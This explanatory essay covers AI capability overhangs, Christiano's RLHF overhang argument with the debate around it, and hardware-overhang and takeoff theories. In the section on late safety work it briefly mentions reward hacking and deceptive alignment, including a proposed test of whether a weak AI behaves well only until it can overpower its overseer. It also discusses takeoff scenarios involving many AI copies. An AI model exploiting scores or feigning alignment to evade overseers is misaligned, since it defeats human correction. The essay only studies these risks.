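# Capability overhangs in AI: whether underestimating AI systems delays progress and then makes it more abrupt

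## What a capability overhang is

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model trained on internet text. By July, users were finding new abilities so quickly that the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020), in *July 2020 News*, reported having doubled a page of examples to keep up. Nineteen months after the GPT-3 paper, researchers showed that asking a language model to reason step by step often improves its answers considerably. The software researcher Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, treats this as the late discovery that a public model had been much more capable than anyone thought. The discovery did not require changing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

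A capability overhang is a gap between what AI systems could do and what people know they can do, get them to do or use them for. The word "overhang" suggests that something has built up and might come down all at once. Writers use the term for at least four gaps. People may underrate a system (a perception gap), ask it for things in a way that gets poor results (an elicitation gap), leave a good system idle (a use gap), or own computing power that nobody has yet used for AI (a compute overhang). Different people can close each gap, at very different speeds, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

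### How developers make and run a language model

Developers start with pretraining. They show a neural network a vast amount of text and repeatedly adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The size of the remaining error is called the loss. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. If someone gives it an exam question, it may well write a second exam question, since one question often follows another in its training text.

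A prompt is the text that a user gives the model, and it does not change the model's weights. With a base model, it takes considerable skill to write a prompt whose most likely continuation is also the useful one. One way is to put three solved problems before the unsolved one.

Fine-tuning does change them. It is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes a step beyond this, and most of the argument about overhangs and RLHF depends on what it does, so here it is in order:

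1. The developer takes a model, usually one already fine-tuned on sample answers, and has it write two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. People compare the responses and mark the one they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It assigns each response a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores so that the probability of people preferring response A to response B comes out as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of two points means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time.
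4. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's weights towards responses that score well. The quantity it tries to raise is the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language model tends to find odd texts that the reward model overrates.

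People therefore provide only the comparisons. The reward model then takes their place, so the developer can train on far more responses than people could read. Post-training is the general term for all changes made to the weights after the base model exists, including fine-tuning and RLHF.

A scaffold is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A simple scaffold for programming prompts the model for code, runs the code, adds any error message to the next prompt, and repeats until the tests pass. The weights stay fixed too, but the model and scaffold together can finish tasks that the model fails in a single attempt.

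Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to set a model's weights. A standard estimate is 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Running a finished model takes only about 2 × *N* operations per token, so the machines that trained GPT-3 could have processed about 900 billion tokens with the finished model in the same time and at the same efficiency. Anyone with enough computing power to train a model can therefore run many copies of it, and the oldest sense of "overhang" refers to this ability.

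### Four gaps that share one name

**The perception gap** is the difference between what existing systems can do and what people believe they can do. It holds back the investment, regulation or alarm that would follow if people knew. Anyone with a convincing demonstration can set off this reaction, and news of a demonstration travels in days.

The gap opens easily because nobody can read a model's abilities off its weights. According to *AI Governance Challenges Part 1*, from the European think tank CFG, researchers can test a model or watch people use it, but they have to infer the rest. The training process doesn't give much warning either. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers can predict a model's loss in advance but not its specific skills. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman,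 2023) adds that a model often fails a task consistently while a model trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale does it well. Each new model therefore has possible abilities that nobody has checked for.

The gap depends on whose beliefs are considered. A laboratory's staff may understand a system's abilities better than the public does, but the public may know more if a million users discover by chance something the laboratory never tried. People can also overestimate a system, which creates a gap in the opposite direction.

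The **elicitation gap** is the difference between what a trained model does under ordinary use or testing and what it does with better prompts, tools or further training. Elicitation is the effort to get that better performance. The usual example is the instruction to think step by step, because it is so easy to add. Kojima and colleagues added one sentence to each problem they gave an off-the-shelf model with 175 billion weights, and its accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems called MultiArith rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, according to the abstract reproduced in *Impact of “Let's think step by step” is all you need*. Once someone publishes a sentence like that, every user can get the gain the same day. A good scaffold takes longer to build, perhaps weeks or months. Fine-tuning is available only to people who have the model's weights or can buy the service from its developer.

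Nobody can measure the full size of this gap, because the best performance found so far is only a lower bound on the best performance possible. A model may fail at a task it can do just because the prompt was bad. Further training can also teach new abilities as well as elicit existing ones. If a few hundred examples turn a model that fails at chess problems into one that solves them, the ability was very likely already there in some form. After a billion examples, that claim would be hard to defend. No sharp line separates eliciting from teaching, and the two have become harder to tell apart as developers have moved more of their compute into post-training.

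**The use gap** is the difference between what available systems can do and what people and firms do with them. It includes reports that people still write by hand and software that nobody has commissioned. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* describes executives at OpenAI and Microsoft arguing that users, rather than models, have become the bottleneck. Employers, schools, hospitals, individual users and the companies that design the products can close this gap, but they mostly do so slowly. A firm has to decide who checks the output and who is liable for mistakes, and it may have to reorganise a department before the tool saves any time.

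There can be a large use gap without an elicitation gap. Suppose a model translates commercial contracts, and a plain request yields an acceptable translation 96 times in 100. Testers spend a year trying cleverer prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and the figure stays at 96, so as far as anyone can tell there is no elicitation gap. Now suppose that firms in some country need 10,000 contracts translated each year and send 9,500 of them to human translators, because their insurers won't cover machine translation. The model would have translated about 9,120 of those acceptably, so the use gap is large. There need not be a perception gap either, since the firms may all know the 96% figure. A change in the insurance terms would help them a lot, while a better prompt wouldn't help. The reverse is also possible. If a plain request gave 40 good translations in 100, an undiscovered prompt would give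 96, and firms were already using the model for everything it did well at 40, there would be a large elicitation gap and no use gap.

**Compute overhang** is computing power that already exists, or could quickly be bought, but is not yet used to train or run the most capable AI possible. Unlike the other gaps, which concern existing systems, it concerns systems that developers could build or extra copies they could start. The unused resources are chips, factories and money. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* even counts the semiconductor industry that existed before ChatGPT, whose enormous manufacturing base AI developers could draw on once demand appeared. Only those with the hardware or the funds can use these resources. Starting more copies of a finished model on idle machines might take hours, a much larger training run takes months, and anything that depends on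 new factories takes years.

The gaps can widen one another. Investors who underrate AI leave compute unused, and users who underrate a model don't look for better prompts. A mistake about existing systems could therefore affect the pace of developing new ones.

### Where the word comes from

The term "hardware overhang" goes back at least to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. In his post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky worried that computers had advanced far ahead of AI theory, so people owned very fast machines that they did not know how to use for thinking. Getting the theory right could then produce a "huge, discontinuous jolt". He was already using the word more broadly, describing experimental data that people had gathered but not used efficiently as a "still subtler" overhang.

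Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a report on a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, used the term for a situation in which good software arrives only after decades of improvement in chips. The first human-level AI would then need only a small part of the available hardware, so its owners could run many copies, or faster ones, straight away. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, called this "computing overhang", and Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence*, published that year, when he discussed how fast such a transition might be. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives much the same definition and also describes the opposite case, in which software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for a while.

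The meaning shifted with GPT-3. In July 2020, the machine learning researcher Jones defined an overhang in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* as having long had the ability to build transformative AI without anyone realising it was possible. In his version, the chips and methods already exist, but nobody spends the money until a success like GPT-3 convinces them it can be done. He expected projects a hundred times larger than GPT-3 within months, but nine months later no publicly known project had come close.

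By then "compute overhang" had several meanings, and none ever became standard. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, describes asking friends what the term meant and getting different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this definition as useless, with some reason, because how much hardware is "enough" depends entirely on how good the methods are. The post favors defining the term as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* instead emphasizes new algorithms that get far more out of existing machines.

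The term "capability overhang", for abilities hidden in models that people already have, dates back at least to 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT came out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used it in his newsletter, *Import AI 310* (Clark, 2022), while discussing a list of 137 abilities that appear in larger language models but not in smaller ones. He wrote as if regular readers would know the phrase, so it may well be older. He concluded that "today's models are far more capable than we think" and that the techniques for exploring them were "very juvenile". Clark was describing both a gap in perception, since nobody had thought to test for some abilities, and a gap in elicitation, since the techniques for exploring models were crude. His evidence bears mainly on the gap in perception, because a list of skills that come with scale shows that new models surprise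 people but doesn't show how much better a given model would do with a better prompt.

Clark applied the term to GPT-4 in March 2023, writing that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of its abilities when it came out. Willison quotes the passage on his weblog. Christiano, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, used "overhang" for scaffolds that turn language models into agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps.

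In January 2026 OpenAI used the phrase in a different sense. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026), who heads the company's programme for governments, places the overhang "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else". This is close to the use gap, but it compares users with other users. If everybody used AI equally badly, Osborne's overhang would vanish and the use gap would remain. His remedy is wider and deeper adoption, in which OpenAI has a commercial interest. This sense of the phrase has little to do with the sudden jolt that Yudkowsky had in mind, so it would be a mistake to apply the old fear to it, or to use the new figures on AI use to support that fear.

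### The question in parts

Whether an overhang is worrying depends on several claims that people tend to conflate. One is that a particular gap exists between what AI systems can do and what people get them to do. For example, firms may use AI for less than it can do even if skilled testers' prompts already draw out its full abilities.

Underestimating what AI models can do might slow progress by keeping money and researchers away. But if the few companies that train the largest models know what those models can do, the public's mistake may slow them very little.

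The history of GPT-3 gives mixed evidence on whether a capability overhang closes suddenly. Adding a single sentence to the prompt greatly improved GPT-3's performance on arithmetic problems, but users found its other abilities piecemeal over months and years. Many such small jumps at different times can add up to fairly smooth progress.

Closing an overhang suddenly may be worse than making the same progress evenly. Sandberg thought that a sharp and unpredictable breakthrough would catch most societies unprepared and leave little time to make the systems safe. But a slowdown beforehand also gives people more time, and how useful that time is depends on whether they can prepare for systems whose abilities they don't yet believe in. In January 2023, Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop RLHF, argued that avoiding the technique would have slowed progress but made later change more abrupt.

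## Christiano's argument that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang

Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015 and worked on the idea at OpenAI from 2017. Before then, he recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human evaluations were too expensive to be a practical way to train AI. He meant RLHF as a first step towards handling work too complicated for people to judge reliably, because nobody could build the more elaborate methods this required until the simple one worked. OpenAI completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and in November 2022 the company launched ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF.

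By the time he wrote, some people in AI safety thought that this work had done more harm than good. They argued that RLHF makes AI more useful and so more profitable, and that the profits speed up the development of dangerous systems, leaving less time for alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people want). A month earlier, Grace (2022) had complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared extinction from AI hardly ever considered slowing it down. She listed reasons she had heard against trying, two of which also appear in Christiano's argument: that faster progress now might force slower progress later, and that safety work is best done just before dangerous systems arrive. She thought many of the reasons she listed were at least somewhat wrong.

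Christiano gave several answers to the complaint about RLHF. He thought that it had little effect on AI companies' revenue, since other techniques worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed it anyway. He also distrusted the idea of slowing AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. That might keep taxes down, but it probably wouldn't reduce the harm they do. His argument about overhangs comes last and is only four sentences long.

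### The argument step by step

1. Without RLHF, people would underestimate AI systems for longer.
2. While they did so, they would invest less, and progress would be slower.
3. Eventually they would notice their mistake. Spending would then grow faster than it otherwise would have, from a lower starting level.
4. The great majority of effective safety work will happen when people have systems that are much closer to posing a risk.
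5. Faster growth at the end would therefore use up the time when safety work is most effective. In expectation, this loss cancels most of the benefit of the earlier delay.

Someone who tries a base model for five minutes will probably conclude that it is stupid, but after RLHF a plain request is usually enough to get a good answer. RLHF therefore narrows the elicitation gap for ordinary users, which in turn narrows the perception gap among investors and the public. If developers avoid RLHF, both gaps remain and investors hold back. Chips keep improving in the meantime, so a compute overhang builds up too.

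Christiano hedged the argument more than people who quote it tend to. He wrote that avoiding RLHF "at best introduces an important overhang", so an overhang is the result if the critics' strategy slows anything at all. The effects "claw back most of the benefits" of the delay, so some benefits remain. "In expectation" refers to an average over possible outcomes, and the delay may turn out well in some of them. The argument therefore gives nobody a reason to speed up AI for its own sake, but it makes acceleration a weaker objection to work that is worth doing for other reasons, such as research that helps with harder alignment problems. When a commenter took him to be recommending a rush towards advanced AI, he replied that this was not the plan.

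Christiano quantified the argument the following month, in the comments on a rebuttal by the AI safety company Conjecture, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). He found it plausible that if something made AI look a year more advanced than it otherwise would, dangerous AI would arrive only half a year sooner, because companies would still need time to scale up spending, train people and build products. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later, so it would break even if later years were twice as valuable as present ones.

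The same calculation applies to a slowdown. Let *r* be the number of late years lost for each early year gained, and let *w* be the value of a late year measured in early years. Each year of delay is then worth 1 − *rw* early years. Christiano's figures, *r* = 0.5 and *w* = 2, give zero. With *w* = 1.5, a quarter of the benefit remains, which is roughly what "most of the benefits" implies. He also thought that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done close to a catastrophe, though he put the average difference lower. With *w* = 10, delay does harm if *r* is above 0.1.

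Even so, Christiano thought faster progress had probably stopped being good around the time of GPT-3. He guessed that the world would have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, because developers would have used up the easy improvements early and people would have had longer to respond to the risk. He thought faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful, but less harmful than it would look to someone who ignored overhangs.

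### Why he prefers the more expensive training run

Christiano also thought it would be significantly better if the training run that produces transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. He didn't explain this preference at length, but it follows from his worry about fast growth from a low base. Chips get cheaper and methods improve even when spending is flat, so developers can buy the same result for less each year. If they limit spending for long enough, they may reach transformative AI with a run that costs a small fraction of what they could afford.

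The danger then comes from the next run. Suppose the richest developer can raise $20 billion. After a successful $1 billion run, it could immediately pay for one 20 times larger, and the world might have only a few months to get used to the first system before a far stronger one arrived. After a $10 billion run, it could only double the size. Many more companies and governments can also afford a $1 billion run, so more of them would have to join any agreement to be careful. And before spending $10 billion on a run, developers would probably have built systems for $1 billion and $3 billion that researchers could study.

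But the two prices also imply different dates. If the cost of a given result halves every year (an invented rate), it takes 3.3 years to fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. Choosing the expensive run may mean giving up those 3.3 years in exchange for more gradual progress. That could well be a good trade, but the prices alone aren't enough to show whether it is.

### Two invented worlds

The effect of a delay on the last few years before AI becomes dangerous depends on how fast spending grows once the delay ends. In an invented example, safety work becomes much more useful once the largest training run costs $1 billion, and AI becomes dangerous once that run costs $8.1 billion.

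In World A, developers see what AI can do. The cost of their largest training run starts at $100 million and triples every year, reaching $900 million in year 2, $2.7 billion in year 3 and $8.1 billion in year 4. In World B, people underestimate AI for two years, and the cost grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, from $100 million to $225 million. Then they notice their mistake. If the cost now grows by a factor of 6 a year, it reaches $1.35 billion in year 3 and $8.1 billion in year 4, the same year as in World A.

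If spending grows by a factor of *g* each year, it takes ln 8.1 / ln *g* years to go from $1 billion to $8.1 billion. The table gives the results for World A and three versions of World B.

| World and growth factor | Reaches $1 billion (year) | Reaches $8.1 billion (year) | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 throughout | 2.1 | 4.0 | 1.9 years |
| B: 1.5 for two years, then 6 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 years |
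| B: 1.5 for two years, then 4 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 years |
| B: 1.5 for two years, then 3 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 years |

With sixfold growth, danger arrives on the same date in both worlds, but World B spends 0.7 more years in the early period and 0.7 fewer in the late period, which is more useful. This is the clearest case of what Christiano fears. With fourfold growth, danger arrives 0.6 years later in World B, which gains a year in the early period and loses 0.4 years in the late one. The delay is therefore worthwhile unless a late year is worth more than about 2.5 early ones. With threefold growth, danger arrives 1.3 years later in World B, and the late period is as long as in World A.

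In that last version, the annual growth factor still doubles in year 2, from 1.5 to 3, but this only returns spending growth to the rate it would have had anyway. People living through it might well call the change abrupt, and they might blame an overhang. Christiano's argument depends on catch-up growth, meaning growth faster than the rate in World A, and an observer can't tell from a sudden acceleration alone whether catch-up growth is happening.

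The example also assumes that dangerous AI costs $8.1 billion in both worlds. If better chips and methods lowered that cost while World B was slow, World B would reach dangerous AI sooner than the table shows, which would strengthen Christiano's argument.

### Whether growth catches up

Christiano thought that failing to think of RLHF, or of asking a model to reason step by step, was a particularly bad reason for slow progress, because people can fix it quickly without first building a factory. Investors can also move money quickly once they change their minds. But he didn't think everything could catch up, and his guess that *r* is about a half already allows for the things that take time.

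If progress is purely exponential, which is the simplest model, there is no catch-up at all. Conjecture argued in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that small early advances have large effects later because progress compounds, and illustrated this with a graph of two rising curves. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, objected in the comments that the "small" advance in the graph was equal to between a third and a half of the time left until catastrophe. He pointed out that if abilities grow at a constant percentage rate, an advance shortens the wait by exactly the time that everyone else would have needed to make it. For example, if abilities double every year and one group suddenly adds 5%, every later milestone arrives about 26 days early, whether the group makes its discovery in year 1 or year 9.

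Shah was right about the graph, and Conjecture replied that it was only an illustration. But Shah's correction also creates a difficulty for Christiano, whom he was defending. Under constant percentage growth, a setback delays every later milestone by the same amount, so the intervals between them don't change. In the notation above, *r* is zero, and delay is purely beneficial. Catch-up growth requires another cause, such as chips and trained staff that accumulate during the delay and can then be used all at once.

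In the same discussion, a researcher at AI Impacts described an unpublished attempt to look for this effect. If technologies follow an underlying trend, progress should slow after an unusually large advance until the trend catches up, but if advances come at random, there should be no slowdown. In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance didn't appear to change the later percentage rate of progress. This is weak evidence against Christiano's claim that faster progress now means slower progress later, because the data set was small and probably incomplete, the researcher had done no rigorous statistics, and most of the trends were close to exponential. The researcher's best guess was still that Christiano was right.

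Conjecture and Christiano also disagreed about how much the delay in adopting step-by-step prompting had slowed AI progress. According to Conjecture, a small group around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a language model, knew for several years that such prompting improved a model's answers. AI companies began to train their models on step-by-step reasoning once the technique was public knowledge, and Conjecture thought the wait had slowed progress drastically. Christiano replied that the technique caught on at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, and that researchers inside the laboratories had often discussed it. He thought the delay had almost no effect on when advanced AI would arrive, and that any effect must have come from slower investment.

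Conjecture's account of step-by-step prompting supports Christiano's premise that hidden ability slows progress, while Christiano's own account suggests that this well-known case of hidden ability hardly mattered. If Christiano is right, step-by-step prompting is a poor example of a dangerous overhang, because there was little delay to make up. If Conjecture is right, keeping quiet about it delayed progress by several years, and the question is how much of that delay faster progress later made up.

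A gap may also stay open for a long time. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. Conjecture thought that AI research might have taken a different direction if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn attention to ever larger language models. In that case there would have been no later catch-up, since researchers would have been working on something else. Christiano thought this very unlikely for RLHF, because conversations at OpenAI before he began the work had led him to believe that people there would have tried reinforcement learning on language models anyway.

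Closing a gap early can also attract investment that would never have come otherwise. Another commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* described a button that produces half of all the remaining research at once and then stops research until the old schedule has caught up. Pressing it would remove the overhang without bringing dangerous AI any closer. Real demonstrations differ because investors who see an impressive one tend to spend more afterwards. The commenter concluded that closing an overhang is obviously good only if somebody would almost certainly have closed it anyway and closing it early doesn't affect later progress. Christiano's claim doesn't need to meet this strict standard, since he says only that overhangs reduce the harm from progress. But extra investment does lower *r*, which makes that reduction smaller.

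### Whether late safety work is worth so much more

Christiano values the late years because researchers can learn more about alignment problems from a system that shows them than from arguments about a system that might. They worry about reward hacking, in which an AI gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and about deceptive alignment, in which it behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later. Christiano's own experience supports his argument. He had expected some successors to RLHF, such as having AI systems debate one another before a human judge, to start working on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. He was wrong by a factor of about a hundred, and he admitted that researchers could have waited and done something else in the meantime.

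The history of RLHF is evidence for the value of early work. In mid-2017 Christiano and a colleague tried it on an older type of language model, and the results weren't good enough to pursue. He planned to finish a proper version in the first half of 2018, but his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. Five years passed between the first attempt and ChatGPT. If researchers had waited until the danger was close and had only 1.2 years left, they might not have finished. Christiano could answer that better models make the same work faster, and he did say that RLHF was getting easier all the time. But his defence of working on RLHF rests largely on the value of starting early, since he says people need to build the basic solutions before they can make progress on the harder ones.

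Some of the experiments he wanted also don't need systems that are close to dangerous. He suggested training a weak AI under an even weaker overseer, to see whether it behaves well only until it can overpower the overseer. Researchers can run this experiment years before dangerous systems exist, and he expected the results to carry over to stronger systems to a useful degree. The more they carry over, the less advantage later years have over earlier ones for this research.

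The AI theorist Nate Soares thinks that alignment research consists largely of steps that have to happen in order, while work on AI abilities is easier to divide among many people. If he is right, a rush of alignment researchers in the final year won't replace a decade of slower work. Christiano disagreed and thought that Soares had given no real evidence or argument for this view. Christiano's tenfold figure is also a guess, and nobody in the discussion had measurements.

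Institutions also need calendar time. A law that takes three years to draft and pass won't fit into the last phase of either hypothetical world, so legislators would have to start earlier. They are unlikely to do so if they underestimate AI, and Christiano argues that avoiding RLHF makes people underestimate it for longer. Mostly the minority who were already worried would then make use of the extra years. He thought that so little was being done in 2018 to reduce the risk that losing a week of that work made almost no difference, and he expected both safety funding and wider preparation to grow as the danger became more immediate. A commenter on his reply to Conjecture was less sure that earlier awareness would help, arguing that some people who learned about the risks of AI had responded by trying to build it faster.

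Conjecture also objected to waiting for the late years because nobody knows when they begin. It argued that developers have no theory for predicting which abilities are safe in which model, so each advance is a gamble at worsening odds. Researchers may believe they are studying a nearly dangerous system when it is already dangerous. Christiano accepted that AI able to do research would speed up the risks as well as the alignment work, perhaps by about the same amount, but he still thought it "incredibly important" to have nearly dangerous systems to study. He also admitted that he might be wrong about 2023 in either direction. Faster progress could turn out to have helped if useful safety work had barely begun by then, or to have done serious harm if dangerous AI was very close.

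### How much avoiding RLHF could hide

Christiano's argument about overhangs is in some tension with his claim that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". If imitation learning (training a model to copy good examples) works nearly as well, a developer who avoids RLHF will use that instead, and users will see most of what the model can do, leaving little for them to discover later.

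His evidence for the claim was a comparison of two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained on highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. He thought the difference between them was real but modest. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* who had used OpenAI's models on most days for a year had a similar impression, and had noticed a much larger improvement between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another commenter pointed out that the two newer models had a different base model from GPT-3, so that larger improvement doesn't show the effect of fine-tuning alone.

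A critic answered with the example of Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became known for hostile and erratic replies. Based on Gwern's guesses, the critic believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. If so, a company might need RLHF to make a chatbot it can sell. Christiano thought that Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. How rarely a chatbot does something appalling is what matters to a large company, and average performance on ordinary tasks may well not measure that. Christiano and the critic also disagreed about how much investment ChatGPT had brought into AI.

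Christiano's two claims don't contradict each other. If RLHF has good substitutes, avoiding it brings only a short delay, and both the benefit of the delay and the cost of the overhang shrink in proportion, so the sign of 1 − *rw* stays the same. But then the overhang can't be as "important" as he called it. In a footnote added long afterwards, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. If so, any catch-up growth after leaving that work undone would have had only those few days to recover. He did think that RLHF was becoming more important with time, so that avoiding it for many years would create a larger overhang, but he also thought it was becoming ever more certain that somebody would use it, which makes many years of avoidance hard to imagine.

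He had another defence that doesn't depend on overhangs at all. Under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, he estimated the total harm that safety researchers do by making AI more capable, as a share of the good they do. He multiplied three guesses:

- safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of all AI researchers;
- when they ignore the side effects of their work, they advance AI abilities about 10% as much as they would by working on abilities directly;
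- speeding up AI by a month does about 10 times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good.

The product is between 1% and 10%. Christiano then lowered his own figure to about 1%, partly because research is only one of the factors that bring advanced AI closer. The estimate covers all safety researchers together, so it already includes the many small accelerations that Conjecture warned would add up. He thought he and his critics differed most on the second guess. If safety work advances AI abilities as much as direct work on them does, the product rises to between 10% and 100%, and researchers should consider this effect when they choose projects. If the best alignment work advances them ten times as much as direct work, as some critics seemed to believe, the harm is at least as large as the benefit.

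RLHF may therefore be one of the weaker cases for Christiano's argument, because it had substitutes and many people were likely to think of it. He later applied similar reasoning to language model agents in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, arguing that publishing what agents can and can't do significantly reduces risk, even if it attracts investment. If agents are weak only because few people have tried to improve them, easy improvements accumulate, and developers will make them quickly once the incentives grow. Such an overhang could be much larger than a few days. People also apply the argument to a deliberate pause in training, which could create an even larger overhang.

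## Theories of when AI progress jumps

Constant percentage growth gives no catch-up after a delay, so anyone who expects a slowdown to end in a rush needs a mechanism for it. Writers on AI have proposed several, often without distinguishing between them. Resources may pile up unused until somebody finds the missing piece. A problem may be so neglected that the first serious attempt at it makes a large advance. Steady improvement may cross a threshold beyond which it suddenly matters. Or AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. Christiano's argument depends a good deal on which mechanism is at work, because a longer wait adds to a pile of unused resources but doesn't change a threshold.

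### Stored hardware

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a popular forecast that computers as powerful as a human brain will be cheap within a few decades, that software for human-level AI will follow within two more decades, and that human-level AI should therefore arrive before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step, because people could have fast enough computers without knowing how to program them. Sandberg had some sympathy with this objection, and noted in *Why early singularities are softer* that a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 and a twentyfold increase in the number of people in computer science had not made machines comparably more intelligent. He suspected that AI depends on a series of rare ideas, each of which has to wait for the results of earlier experiments. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably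 can't achieve as much as 1,000 people working for ten.

The two men then concluded that AI should grow fairly gradually if it comes early and suddenly if it comes late, a conclusion that both sides of the dispute can use. If hardware limits AI, researchers will build the first human-level system as soon as any affordable machine can run it, probably on one of the largest computers in the world. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so the system's growth will depend on how fast manufacturers make new chips. If software limits AI, chips will keep improving while researchers look for the right software, and a hardware overhang will build up. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently that AI will arrive both late and smoothly.

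The longer the software for human-level AI takes to arrive, the more copies the available hardware will be able to run. Suppose that a $100 million machine could just about run one human-level AI today, if anyone had the software, and that computing power per dollar doubles every two years. If the software arrives *d* years from now, $100 million will buy enough hardware to run 2^(*d*/2) copies, which is 32 after ten years, 1,024 after twenty and about 33,000 after thirty. A government that responds to the discovery by spending $10 billion could run 100 times as many. If computing power per dollar instead doubles every three years, $100 million will run only about 100 copies after twenty years.

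Owners of spare hardware might prefer to run one fast system rather than many ordinary ones. Salamon (2011) pointed out that brains run at a fixed rate, whereas software runs faster on a faster machine, and she listed copying as a separate advantage. She and Luke Muehlhauser wrote in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that such copies could soon outnumber people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described the speed at which a system improves as the skilled effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. Spare hardware reduces that resistance, because the owners can make the system more powerful just by giving it more machines. Bostrom thought there might be a content overhang too, since a system that learned to read well could take in the whole internet at once.

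All this assumes that the last piece of software arrives nearly complete, after years in which no partial version could make good use of the hardware. Better algorithms can get far more out of a machine. LessWrong cites a 2010 report by scientific advisers to the US president on a benchmark for production planning, which computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. But these gains took fifteen years, and people used each improvement as it came.

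Shulman and Sandberg's early case is also less reassuring for modern AI. They assumed that running the first human-level AI would take nearly all the hardware its builders could afford, but whoever can train a large neural network can also run many copies of it. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* uses published figures to estimate that the builders of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than 1,000 times the number of people who work for Intel or Google. So there would be spare hardware even if the software arrived without delay.

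Developers have had spare machines like these with every large model so far, but the machines have not by themselves caused an explosion. A hundred million copies of a program that can't do a job are not much better than one. The spare machines start to matter once the program is good enough to be worth copying, and developers will first copy weaker systems that can do part of the work. How abrupt the change is therefore depends on how quickly the program improves.

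Sandberg anticipated Christiano's defence of RLHF by more than a decade. He wrote that if AI that arrives late would arrive suddenly, one response is to remove the software obstacles now, while there is less hardware to exploit. He presumed this would be very hard, because anyone who could do it easily would already have done so. He also considered slowing chip improvement, and asked who would want to. The lack of RLHF was a much easier obstacle to remove than the ones he had in mind.

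### Neglect, and the missing insight

Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that takeoff is more likely to be gradual than sudden, mainly because a slightly worse version of something is easier to develop than the thing itself. If many people want the thing and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will build the worse version first. An AI that could transform the world in a year should therefore come after one that could do it more slowly.

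Christiano proposed a test, which Scott Alexander quotes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, several times the world economy's normal rate, so even a gradual takeoff would feel very fast to people living through it. Christiano was moderately confident that takeoff would be gradual, but he gave a sudden one about a one in three chance.

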